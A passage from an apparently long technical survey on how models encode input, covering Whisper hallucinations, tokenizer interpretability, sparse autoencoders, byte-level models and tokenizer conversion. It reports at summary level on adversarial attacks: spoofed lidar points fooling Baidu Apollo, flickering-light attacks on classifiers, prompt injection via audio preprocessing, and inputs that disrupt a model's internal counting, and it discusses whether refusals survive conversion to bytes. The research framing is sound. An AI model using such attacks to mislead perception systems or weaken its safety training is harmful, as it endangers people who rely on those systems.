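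### Sound: sampling, filtering and silence

Recordings can suffer from aliasing too. The rule, known as the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, is the same one that Quiring and colleagues apply to pictures:

sampling rate ≥ 2 × highest frequency in the signal

At Whisper's 16,000 readings per second, a recording can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. If software simply kept 16,000 readings per second of a 10,000-hertz whistle, the whistle would turn into a 6,000-hertz tone (16,000 − 10,000). Resampling software therefore first filters out everything above the limit. A traditional telephone line uses 8,000 readings per second and carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". Converting the call to 16,000 readings per second afterwards matches Whisper's input rate but doesn't restore the missing sound.

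Speech recognizers sometimes fill pauses with invented text. Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, so during silence or background noise it relies mostly on which words usually come next. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found entire invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts they examined. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about a person.

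Invented sentences were more common for speakers with longer pauses. Many of these speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so other features of their speech may also have contributed. The tests used Whisper as it was in 2023, so the 1% rate may not apply to newer systems. But even a low rate matters in medicine or law, because a reader can't tell from the transcript which sentences were invented.

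Developers often remove silence before transcription with a *voice activity detector*, a small program that marks where someone is speaking. *WhisperX* (Bain and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting recordings this way improved the transcripts. But the detector discards quiet or hesitant speech on a strict setting and lets noise through to the recognizer on a loose one.

Whisper also has a built-in check that skips a segment if two conditions are met. The model must give a special "no speech" token a probability above 0.6, and the average log probability of the text it would have written must be below −1, which is a typical probability of about 37% per token. Radford and colleagues combined the conditions because the first wasn't reliable enough alone. However, a stock phrase can be very probable as text even if nobody said it. If its average log probability is above −1, Whisper keeps the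 phrase.

Attackers might exploit audio processing as they have exploited image resizing. The summary of the 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that could carry prompt injections, but gives no measurements.

### Laser points and camera pictures in driving

Many self-driving cars use *lidar*, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return, producing a cloud of points in space. A neural network can't easily use an unordered list of points whose length varies, so software usually sorts the points into a regular grid of cells first. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017), an influential early design, used cells 20 centimeters wide and 40 centimeters high. When looking for cars, it kept at most 35 points per cell, chosen at random.

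Grid cells near the car contain many more lidar points than distant ones. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees, neighboring points are about 3.5 centimeters apart at 10 meters and 17.5 centimeters apart at 50 meters. One sweep across a pedestrian half a meter wide therefore gives about 14 points at 10 meters and about three at 50. Cells close to the car may exceed the limit on points per cell and have the extra points discarded, while a distant pedestrian may fill only a handful of cells, with one or two points in each.

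A few false points can create an obstacle, because a few points can decide what a cell contains. Cao, Xiao and colleagues studied Baidu's Apollo driving software in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). Apollo summarized each cell with figures such as the number of points and their greatest height. Adding false laser reflections blindly wasn't enough to fool it, but when the researchers tailored the reflections to the network, about 75% of their attempts made the software detect an obstacle that wasn't there. Apollo has changed since 2019, and a car that also uses cameras and radar can check one sensor against another.

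Cameras also process pictures heavily. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue, so the camera estimates two-thirds of the color values from neighboring points. It then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness, using settings that manufacturers generally choose to make pictures look good to people.

Most cameras also record the rows of a picture one after another. A lamp that flickers thousands of times per second looks steady to a person, but the camera records some rows while the lamp is on and others while it is off, which leaves stripes across the picture. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues used such a lamp to make an ImageNet classifier give a wrong label of their choice in up to 84% of attempts. They tested an object classifier in a laboratory, not a driving system.

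### Turning robot movements into tokens

Robots controlled by language models need an encoding for output as well as input. Google's RT-2 (2023) divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and assigns a token to each step. If a robot's hand can move up to 10 centimeters either way, each step is 20/256 centimeters, or about 0.8 millimeters, which is precise enough for picking up a cup.

The high command rate is the bigger difficulty. A robot arm that needs seven numbers per command and 50 commands per second uses 350 tokens for each second of movement, and most of them are nearly the same as those in the previous command. During training, a model can get almost every token right by repeating the previous command, so there is little pressure on it to learn the task.

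In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on such tokens failed completely at some fast, delicate tasks. Their alternative describes a short stretch of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the same kind of calculation as JPEG compression, and then applies byte-pair encoding to the result. A smooth movement needs only a few of these tokens, and each one adds new information. With this encoding, the models learned the tasks and performed about as well as a leading type of robot model that doesn't use action tokens, in as little as a fifth of the training time.

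## What encoding means for reading a model's internals

*Interpretability* research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. Most of its methods analyze a model in the same units it takes as input, such as tokens or image patches. One method scores how much each token contributed to an answer. Another maps how strongly the model attends to each image patch. A probe reads the model's internal numbers at one position in the sequence.

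Tokens can be awkward units for an explanation. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A contribution score for "he" in that word has no obvious meaning. Low scores for the fragments of a misspelled harmful word are just as hard to interpret, because the model may recognize the whole word a few layers later.

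### How early layers reassemble words

In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the token "n", the model has no access to the later token "astern", so the word's last token is the first position where the model has the whole word.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words at that position, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took common words that are normally one token and split them into several, either artificially or by adding a typo. They checked whether the internal numbers at the last fragment were closer to the original word's embedding than to any other. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so for these they inserted the internal numbers into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word.

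| Type of word | Best layers | Recovered there | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token word, split artificially | around 15 | over 80% | 93% |
| One-token word with a typo | around 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always has several tokens | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77% |

In the last test, the model could often write out the word, although it had never received such numbers as input. The model may not know the 23% of words it never recovered, or the test may have missed them.

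As a whole word becomes readable in a model's internals, its individual tokens become harder to detect. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify a token and its neighbors from the model's internal numbers at a single position. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to overwrite both "Star" and "Wars" with a representation of the films. This "erasure" didn't occur at other tokens.

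Erasure doesn't detect words reliably, though. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units that Llama 2 treats as words, they found under 2% of the multi-token words in their texts. Also, a failed probe shows only that a simple classifier can't read the token, so the information may survive in another form.

### Which parts of the model do the assembling

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used *activation patching*, which copies one component's output from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. The researchers also split one-token words in two and compared the late-layer activations (lists of internal numbers) at the last fragment with those for the intact word. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point the same way. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and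 "or".

These scores matter for the model's behavior. The model correctly treats ad + vanced as "advanced", but after advance + d it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Since "poor" and "error" end in the same fragment here, the difference at the last position has to come from the fragment before it. Busigin and Pinter copied outputs from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word:

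share of gap closed = (similarity after copying − similarity before) / (similarity in successful run − similarity before)

Copying the attention output of the second layer raised the average similarity from about 0.43 to about 0.71, which closed 53% of the gap to the successful run's 0.95. After the copying, the model partly represented "poor" even though it had been given "error".

Pairs that share their first fragment, such as fo + lder and fo + od, gave the opposite result. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feedforward network, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feedforward network combines that information with the last fragment.

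Kaplan and colleagues had found the same two steps, but they describe the second as looking up a word in an "inner lexicon". Removing the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word lowered recovery of that word from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random made little difference. Busigin and Pinter dispute that this step is a lookup, because similarity rose smoothly as they strengthened the feedforward output, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. Their argument is weaker if the curve averages many words, because jumps at different points would blend into a smooth curve.

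The two studies also measure different things, which may explain why they report different depths. Busigin and Pinter place the main step in the second layer, using patching to measure when the last position has enough information for the rest of the network to finish the word. Kaplan and colleagues recover most words several layers later, using tests that measure when the finished word is readable.

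All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested used both steps. Those that use rotary encoding, which encodes the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while those that learn a separate list of numbers for each absolute position needed five to ten. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of reassembly in a model's weights without running the model. However, the patching experiments cover only English words that have their own token, because they need an intact version to compare with. This excludes rare words and names, for which reassembly probably matters most.

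For now, the place to look for a model's representation of a word is the word's last token, a few layers in. A simple probe can predict from the early layers whether the model will combine the word's tokens correctly, which might let software flag a misread word before the model answers.

### Counting characters without seeing them

A model may also need a quantity that no token contains, such as the length of a line. Emails, program code and old documents often have a maximum line length, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. People can see the margin, but the model has to work out the line's length from its tokens.

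Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and period, but only eight are left, so the line has to end.

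Haiku first makes a rough estimate of the number of characters since the last line break. Several *attention heads*, the units that make up a layer's attention, in effect multiply the number of tokens since the break by four, the average token length, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

The model stores the count as a position along a twisted curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. A straight line would need enormous numbers at one end to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighboring counts apart while avoiding both problems.

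Other heads compare the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. They rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so they respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

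Two interventions support this account. Erasing the six dimensions made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its prediction of other tokens. Replacing the numbers for 42 characters with the average for a different count changed whether Haiku ended the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find inputs that mislead the model. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code. The more a string diverted the heads' attention, the worse the prediction tended to be. When an explanation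 leads researchers to a failure they wouldn't otherwise have looked for, that is good evidence for the explanation.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in open models, though not in the first two layers. Linear probes explained 87% of the variation in character position in Gemma 2 9B, but only 36% in GPT-2. Larger models didn't always predict line breaks better. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%, perhaps because its training data had more text with fixed line lengths. T-Tech didn't test whether changing the curve changes the models' behavior.

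Haiku's curve would have been hard to find by inspecting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probes and patching alone, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress only after breaking the model's internal numbers into simpler parts.

### Features that detect tokens instead of concepts

The best-known tool for breaking down a model's internal numbers is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network. It approximates the numbers at one token as a sum of a few *features* from a list of many thousands:

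internal numbers ≈ constant + strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

For any given token, nearly all the feature strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for a concept such as plant biology, but many features detect only a particular token.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 mostly reconstruct common single tokens. They attribute this to how autoencoders are trained. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the model's internal numbers at each token, and the last few tokens largely determine those numbers, even in later layers. Some short token sequences are also more than a million times as common as others, so the autoencoder reduces its error most by memorizing the common ones.

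Other definitions give much smaller figures. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted a feature only if one complete word clearly dominated the 20 tokens that activated it most. They report 1.48% for GPT-2, but they divided the 364 features found in all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. As a share of the features in all layers, the figure is about 0.12%. Accepting word fragments as well raises the count to 4,227, so requiring a complete word excludes most token detectors.

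The role of these features also depends on the autoencoder. Deleting a feature usually made the model less likely to produce the matching token. But with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the token returned to near its earlier rank among the model's predictions at least 96% of the time. A researcher who used only LlamaScope might conclude that these features hardly matter.

Dooms and Wilhelm propose an autoencoder that looks up a base list of numbers for the current token and adds it to the reconstruction, so the features only have to account for the context. It reconstructed GPT-2's internal numbers as well as a standard autoencoder did, with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of features from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder, but the raters scored only 20 features from each autoencoder.

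Another approach uses the fact that a topic usually lasts longer than a word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the features for high-level content and trains them to activate with similar strength on neighboring tokens. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a plant biology feature should stay active throughout, while a plural noun feature should switch on only at "plants". In tests on exam questions, the reserved features grouped tokens by subject and the others grouped them by part of speech, although the training used no labels for either.

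In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal numbers over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before passing them to the autoencoder, instead of using single tokens as the unit. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they backtrack, so an ordinary autoencoder's feature for backtracking may only detect that word. It would respond to "Please wait by the entrance" and miss "let's return and try another". After the researchers removed such cue words, the chunk autoencoder still found 66% of the backtracking, compared with under 5% for two token-based ones. In the chunk autoencoder, 34.8% of features stood for a stable concept, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary autoencoder.

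Because a chunk feature averages over several tokens, it can't show which one caused a response. This makes it a poor tool for studying a glitch token or a forged role marker, where the problem is a single token. A model has to keep track of which tokens it received, so token detectors aren't mistakes. They are a nuisance mainly when researchers want to find concepts and most of the features describe vocabulary.

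### Patches that distort attention maps

Vision models have a related problem. In many Vision Transformers, attention maps highlight a few patches of empty background, even though people often read these maps as showing which parts of an image the model uses.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), by Darcet and colleagues, traced these artifacts to patches whose internal numbers have unusually high norms. They appeared in three popular models, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. (The norm is the same measure of size that helps to find under-trained tokens.)

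According to the summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), high-norm patches tend to lie in areas where neighboring patches look alike. They retain less information about their own part of the picture than normal patches do, and more about the picture as a whole. The model apparently uses them as scratch space. It can overwrite one patch of blue sky and lose little information, because the surrounding patches contain almost the same thing. A bright spot on the map can therefore mark where the model stores a summary of the picture, even if that part of the picture is irrelevant.

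To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few empty tokens, called *registers*, to the input and trained the model with them. The model can then store its summaries in the registers instead of in the image patches. The attention maps became much cleaner, and the models got better at locating objects without labels.

Retraining a large vision model is expensive, so *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a way to imitate registers in a model that is already trained. The method identifies the neurons that create the high-norm patches and edits their activity while the model runs. Earlier repairs adjusted only the attention in the last layer, which cleans up the attention map but leaves the high-norm patches in place during the earlier computation.

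The number of artifacts counted depends on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of patches with the highest norms. This is useful for comparing outliers with other patches, but every model has some by this definition, so their number can't show whether a model needs registers. A fixed cutoff, such as the norm of 150 that Darcet and colleagues used, avoids that problem but may not suit a model whose norms are on a different scale.

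Language models also develop high-norm tokens, which attract a lot of attention. A token can therefore receive heavy attention without being an important part of the text.

### Would bytes be easier to interpret?

Models that read bytes have no arbitrary fragments such as "astern". This should make them easier to interpret for questions about spelling, because each unaccented English letter has its own position and a researcher can follow it through the network. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) removed parts of byte-level models to find out what lets them manipulate characters, and found that it was mainly attention between individual bytes.

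Bytes may well make questions about meaning harder to answer. A single letter means even less than "astern", and a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, so an explanation has many more positions to cover. The model also has to assemble words from more pieces. Busigin and Pinter's results suggest that this takes more layers, since two-token words were mostly complete by Layer 2 of Llama 2 and six-token words by Layer 6, though they didn't test byte models.

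*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that byte models form larger units. The researchers had a billion-parameter model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention gathered near the ends of word-like chunks and returned to the same few positions while the model copied several letters in a row. The researchers then replaced the individual bytes with averages over chunks of about four bytes in 7 of the 28 layers, all late in the network. Without retraining, the model performed almost as well as before, while the same change badly damaged a model that used ordinary tokens.

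This might help interpretability, because the units would come from the model rather than from a tokenizer's statistics. But researchers would have to find the boundaries first. Wang, Luo and colleagues took the chunks for their intervention from a separate, smaller byte model, so the larger model may divide text differently. Their models also add information about neighboring bytes to each byte's embedding, so even the input at one position describes more than one byte.

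No one seems to have published a comparison of sparse autoencoders trained on byte models and token models. A fair comparison would use two models with the same training text and similar ability. It would score their features on the same passages, because a feature active for one byte covers much less text than one active for a whole token. It should also include the chunk method, which might work equally well on both. Until someone runs such a test, easier interpretation is a weak reason to choose bytes.

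## Models that read bytes, and changing the tokenizer of a trained model

Byte-level models have existed for years, but hardly anyone uses them. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that all leading language models still used tokens in December 2025. One reason is that byte-level models have to process longer input sequences. Another, the paper suggests, is that developers keep improving how they train token models, and a byte model trained from scratch can't keep up without a similar investment.

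### What makes bytes expensive

The toy tokenizer encodes "lowest" as two tokens, while a byte model reads it as six bytes. In ordinary text, the byte sequence is on average at least four times as long as the token sequence. A transformer does much of its work once per position, so a sequence four times as long requires four times as much computation for that part, and 16 times as much for comparing all pairs of positions. Generating text is also slower, because the model produces one byte at a time.

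ByT5 uses a mostly unchanged transformer, despite the longer sequences that come from reading bytes. Reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, since the ByT5 version in TokSuite was only slightly more robust than average.

Newer designs shorten the sequence inside the model. A small network turns each group of bytes into one list of numbers, a large network processes these lists, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation, on a sequence about as short as a token model's. The designs differ mainly in how they group the bytes.

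### Encoding text word by word

The simplest rule is to cut the text after every space. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, built models this way. Suppose one of them has to continue "the newest ":

1. The software cuts the text into "the " and "newest " and puts a word marker in front of each.
2. A small transformer, the encoder, processes the bytes of each word separately. Its output at the marker becomes the word's embedding.
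3. A large transformer, the backbone, processes these embeddings in order. Its output at "newest " is a list of numbers that predicts the next word.
4. Another small transformer, the decoder, spells out that prediction one byte at a time until it produces a word marker.
5. The finished word goes back to the encoder, and the steps repeat.

If a prompt stops inside a word, the word-by-word model's decoder continues from the letters already there. Given "The quick brown fox jumps over the la", it added "zy dog", while a token model trained on the same text added "la la la la".

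Neitemeier and colleagues estimate the computation by multiplying the length of each sequence by the number of parameters that process it:

cost = words × backbone parameters + 2 × (bytes + words) × parameters in each small transformer

An English text of 1,000 tokens has about 690 words and 4,100 bytes. In the largest model, the backbone has 9.2 billion parameters and each of the two small transformers has 55 million. If we measure computation as parameters times positions processed, the backbone uses 690 × 9.2 billion, or 6.3 trillion, and the small transformers add 2 × 4,790 × 55 million, or 0.5 trillion. A token model with 7 billion parameters uses about 7 trillion for the same text. The word-by-word model can therefore have a larger backbone for the same computation, though storing it takes more memory.

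Neitemeier and colleagues compared the two designs with the same computation per document and the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English. The designs scored similarly across 17 tasks. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the largest models scored 32.0% and 32.6%.

The word-by-word design had a clearer advantage when the researchers continued training on German. The token model used a vocabulary built from English text, which split German words into many pieces, and the word-by-word model trained 1.9 times as fast. The word-by-word model also scored higher in German and lost less of its ability in English. A tokenizer built for both languages would probably have narrowed the gap.

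Splitting text at spaces doesn't suit Chinese, and may not suit code or mathematics. Neitemeier and colleagues got promising results with a splitting rule based on the Unicode standard instead.

### Grouping by predictability and learned boundaries

The *Byte Latent Transformer*, or BLT, starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. A small language model estimates the probability p of each possible next byte, and the software calculates the uncertainty:

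uncertainty in bits = −(sum over all possible bytes of p × log₂ p)

After "newes", the letter "t" might have a probability of 99% and one other letter 1%, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.08 bits. After "newest ", there might be 16 equally likely letters, or 4 bits, so a new group would start there. The large network therefore does little computation on letters that are easy to guess. A drawback is that the small prediction model has to keep running when people use the system. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) add in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* that the grouping can become unstable in repetitive text.

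*H-Net* learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. It compares the internal numbers at neighboring bytes, after multiplying each by a learned matrix:

boundary score = (1 − similarity) / 2

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A score above 0.5 starts a new group. During training, a penalty pulls the average group length towards a target, such as six bytes, because the model could otherwise make its groups far too short or too long. Dang and colleagues raise this target gradually from 5 to 6.5. In their example, a model with a fixed target split "checking" after "ch", while their model kept the word whole.

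How a model groups bytes modestly affects its accuracy. Neitemeier and colleagues' smallest model predicted 83.7% of bytes correctly when it grouped them into whole words and 82.6% when it used fixed groups of eight bytes.

### How much more robust are byte models?

Neitemeier and colleagues again provide the cleanest comparison, because they matched the models' training text and computation. They scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the test questions, or capitalized all the letters. The word-by-word models lost less accuracy with every change. With capitals, the token model lost three times as much accuracy as the word-by-word models, and it continued "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" with "by John Updike".

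Capitalization shows an advantage of reading bytes. A byte model has to learn that 26 pairs of letters are related, whereas a token model has to relate the lowercase and capitalized versions of thousands of words, and the two versions often split into different tokens.

Dang and colleagues report a similar advantage on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely ending of a passage from four options. With the text in capitals, their H-Net model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7%, and a token-based Llama model with 1.5 billion scored 29.6%. The H-Net model also scored higher on normal text, 54.9% against 49.0%, but that doesn't fully explain the gap on capitals. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the H-Net model kept about half of its normal score and the Llama model about a fifth. With four other changes, such as deleted or repeated letters, both models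 scored so close to chance that the results mean little. The models trained on the same amount of text, but Dang and colleagues don't say whether they matched the computation. Most of the advantage came from H-Net itself, since the version with a fixed target scored 38.8% on capitals.

A byte model usually processes less text than a token model trained with the same compute. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, avoided much of this disadvantage by giving the model 90% of its training examples in compressed form, for example as ordinary tokens, and the other 10% as bytes. Markers identified the format. Early in training, some examples contained both versions of the same text, which helped the model learn how they correspond. After training, the model used only bytes.

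The table shows how often models with 7 billion parameters solved programming problems. An altered problem counted as solved only if the model solved all five altered versions.

| Training input | Input in the test | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes | Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| 90% tokens, 10% bytes | Bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| 90% output of a neural compressor, 10% bytes | Bytes | 30.5% | 19.8% |

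The model given mixed training with tokens matched the token model on the original problems and kept the robustness of the byte model. Changes in spacing and indentation caused the largest share of the token model's disadvantage, while rewriting the code's syntax hurt every model. The test has only 164 problems, so the 4-point gap between tokens and bytes is about six problems, and the three byte-reading models differ by at most two problems.

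All four models trained with about the same compute but on different amounts of text. A token averaged 3.7 bytes, so the token model received almost four times as much code as the pure byte model. The byte model's lower score on the original problems therefore doesn't show that bytes are harder to learn from.

Mixed training helps only if the model is fairly large. On another version of the programming test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 12.2% with mixed training and 15.9% with bytes alone. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 30.5% with mixed training, 24.4% with bytes alone and 29.3% with tokens alone.

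The encoding also needs to be stable. When Zheng and colleagues used gzip, a common file compression program, the compressed examples made the model worse. Small edits to a text change gzip's output drastically but leave most of the text's tokens unchanged. The model apparently can't find patterns in an encoding that changes so much.

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the largest systems. The biggest byte model here has 14 billion parameters, while Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (2026) describes a model with 397 billion, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Results for released models in TokSuite suggest that the gap in robustness might shrink with more training. A developer who only wants a model to tolerate unusual splits better could first try random splitting during fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

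### Which problems bytes remove

Byte input removes the learned vocabulary and its under-trained entries. A few of the 256 byte values never occur in UTF-8 text, so a model may never learn them, but nobody can produce them by typing. Neitemeier and colleagues use some of these values for their special tokens, which also prevents ordinary text from containing a forged special token, as long as the software rejects input that isn't valid UTF-8.

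Models that read bytes still have other problems. The Latin "a", the Cyrillic "а" and styled versions of the letter have different bytes, and some languages need far more bytes than others for the same sentence. Grouping the bytes by word would reduce the effect of the extra bytes on the large network, but the small networks would still have to process every byte.

Reading bytes also doesn't fill the gaps in safety training. A misspelled request is closer to the original in bytes than in tokens, which may help a byte model recognize it, but the model still has to refuse it. A request that is translated or written in a cipher has entirely different bytes. There seems to be no published test of how often byte-level models refuse harmful requests, with normal or altered spelling. Byte models' better scores on altered questions can't replace such a test, because a model that understands more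 misspellings can also answer more misspelled harmful requests.

### Giving a trained model a new vocabulary

A developer who changes a trained model's vocabulary has to replace its embedding tables. Tokens in both vocabularies can keep their rows. Each new token needs starting values, and a simple choice is the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spell it. If "low" has the embedding (2, 0) and "est" has (0, 4), a new token "lowest" would start at (1, 2). Further training then adjusts these values, sometimes by having the new model learn to match the old model's predictions.

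Minixhofer and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They enlarged its vocabulary first to 200,000 entries and then to 400,000, adding tokens that can span several words. The model became faster because the same text took fewer tokens, and it kept most of its performance. But somewhere between the two sizes, the extra work of scoring every possible next token outweighed the savings. With 2,048 numbers per entry, a table for 400,000 tokens has 819 million numbers, nearly as many as the rest of this small model.

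### Converting a token model to bytes

Minixhofer and colleagues also converted Olmo 3 7B into a byte model, Bolmo 7B. They kept the large network and added small ones that group the input bytes and turn the large network's output back into bytes.

In the first stage, they froze the large network and trained the new parts to imitate the old tokenizer and embedding tables. One part learned to cut the text where the tokenizer would. It has to look one byte ahead to do this. The toy tokenizer, for example, puts a boundary after "es" in "newes" but not in "newest". With the extra byte, this part soon matched the tokenizer more than 99% of the time. The encoder learned to produce numbers that had nearly the same effect on the first four layers as the old embeddings.

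The decoder learned to give each group of bytes the probability that the old model gave the matching token:

P(e) × P(s after e) × P(t and end of group after es) = P(est)

If the old model gives "est" a probability of 0.72, the probabilities of its three bytes might be 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The decoder can't look ahead while generating text, so it predicts each byte together with whether the group ends there.

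The first stage used 9.8 billion tokens' worth of text. In the second, the researchers trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion, which they estimate is under 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The table shows average scores and includes BLT 7B as an example of a byte model trained from scratch.

| Task | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) | BLT 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
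| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Math | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Answers in its own words | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

Math scores fell the most. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training, not to the change from tokens to bytes. Bolmo scored higher on code and was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but on HumanEval, a standard programming test, its first attempt succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 49.0% for Olmo 3.

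The spelling result is partly due to the training text, which included exercises on characters. Reading bytes probably helped too, since Olmo 3 did worse after training on the same text.

Bolmo is faster than Olmo 3, the model it came from, only when its groups average about 6.6 bytes or more. Tokens in its training text average 4.4 bytes. Developers can train Bolmo to use longer groups, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

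The conversion doesn't fully remove the old vocabulary either. Bolmo adds the old embedding of the longest token ending at each byte to that byte's embedding. A badly trained token embedding could therefore still affect the model, and some glitch tokens might survive. Minixhofer and colleagues say the old embedding table is optional, since a larger encoder can generally replace it.

### Would refusals survive the conversion?

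Some later training can carry over without being repeated. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions and copied the changes in its layers to Bolmo:

new Bolmo weight = Bolmo weight + (instruction-trained Olmo weight − base Olmo weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in base Olmo, 0.53 after instruction training and 0.48 in Bolmo, the method adds the 0.03 change to Bolmo's weight, making it 0.51. This raised Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. The method doesn't always work, because the changed layers have to remain compatible with the old embeddings.

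The benchmarks for Bolmo don't include a safety test, and a model's ability to follow instructions about the format of an answer is weak evidence that it will refuse harmful requests. Converting a chatbot after its safety training looks risky, since the second stage trains every layer on text that isn't meant to teach refusals. Even extra training on math problems made a Llama 2 chat model less safe. Until someone measures how conversion affects refusals, it seems wiser to convert the base model first and do the safety training afterwards.

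Researchers could run a simple test of whether converting a safety-trained chatbot to read bytes changes what it refuses. They would give the old and new versions the same harmful and harmless requests, some of them misspelled. They would also need a third version that gets the same additional training but keeps the original tokenizer. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the bytes or the training had changed the refusals.

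### New tokenizers in 2026

Large developers still use tokenizers, but they have changed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it announced an updated tokenizer that "improves how the model processes text" but can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The price per token stayed the same, so some inputs became up to 35% more expensive. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports increases of 32% to 45% in the traffic the company passes to Anthropic's models. OpenRouter didn't compare the two versions on identical text, so a different mix of requests may explain part of the increase.

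Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how more tokens help. Shorter tokens may help because they hide fewer letters and digits from the model, but that is a guess.

In February 2026, Alibaba instead enlarged Qwen's vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 entries while expanding support from 119 to 201 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud reports that encoding and decoding became 10% to 60% more efficient in most languages.

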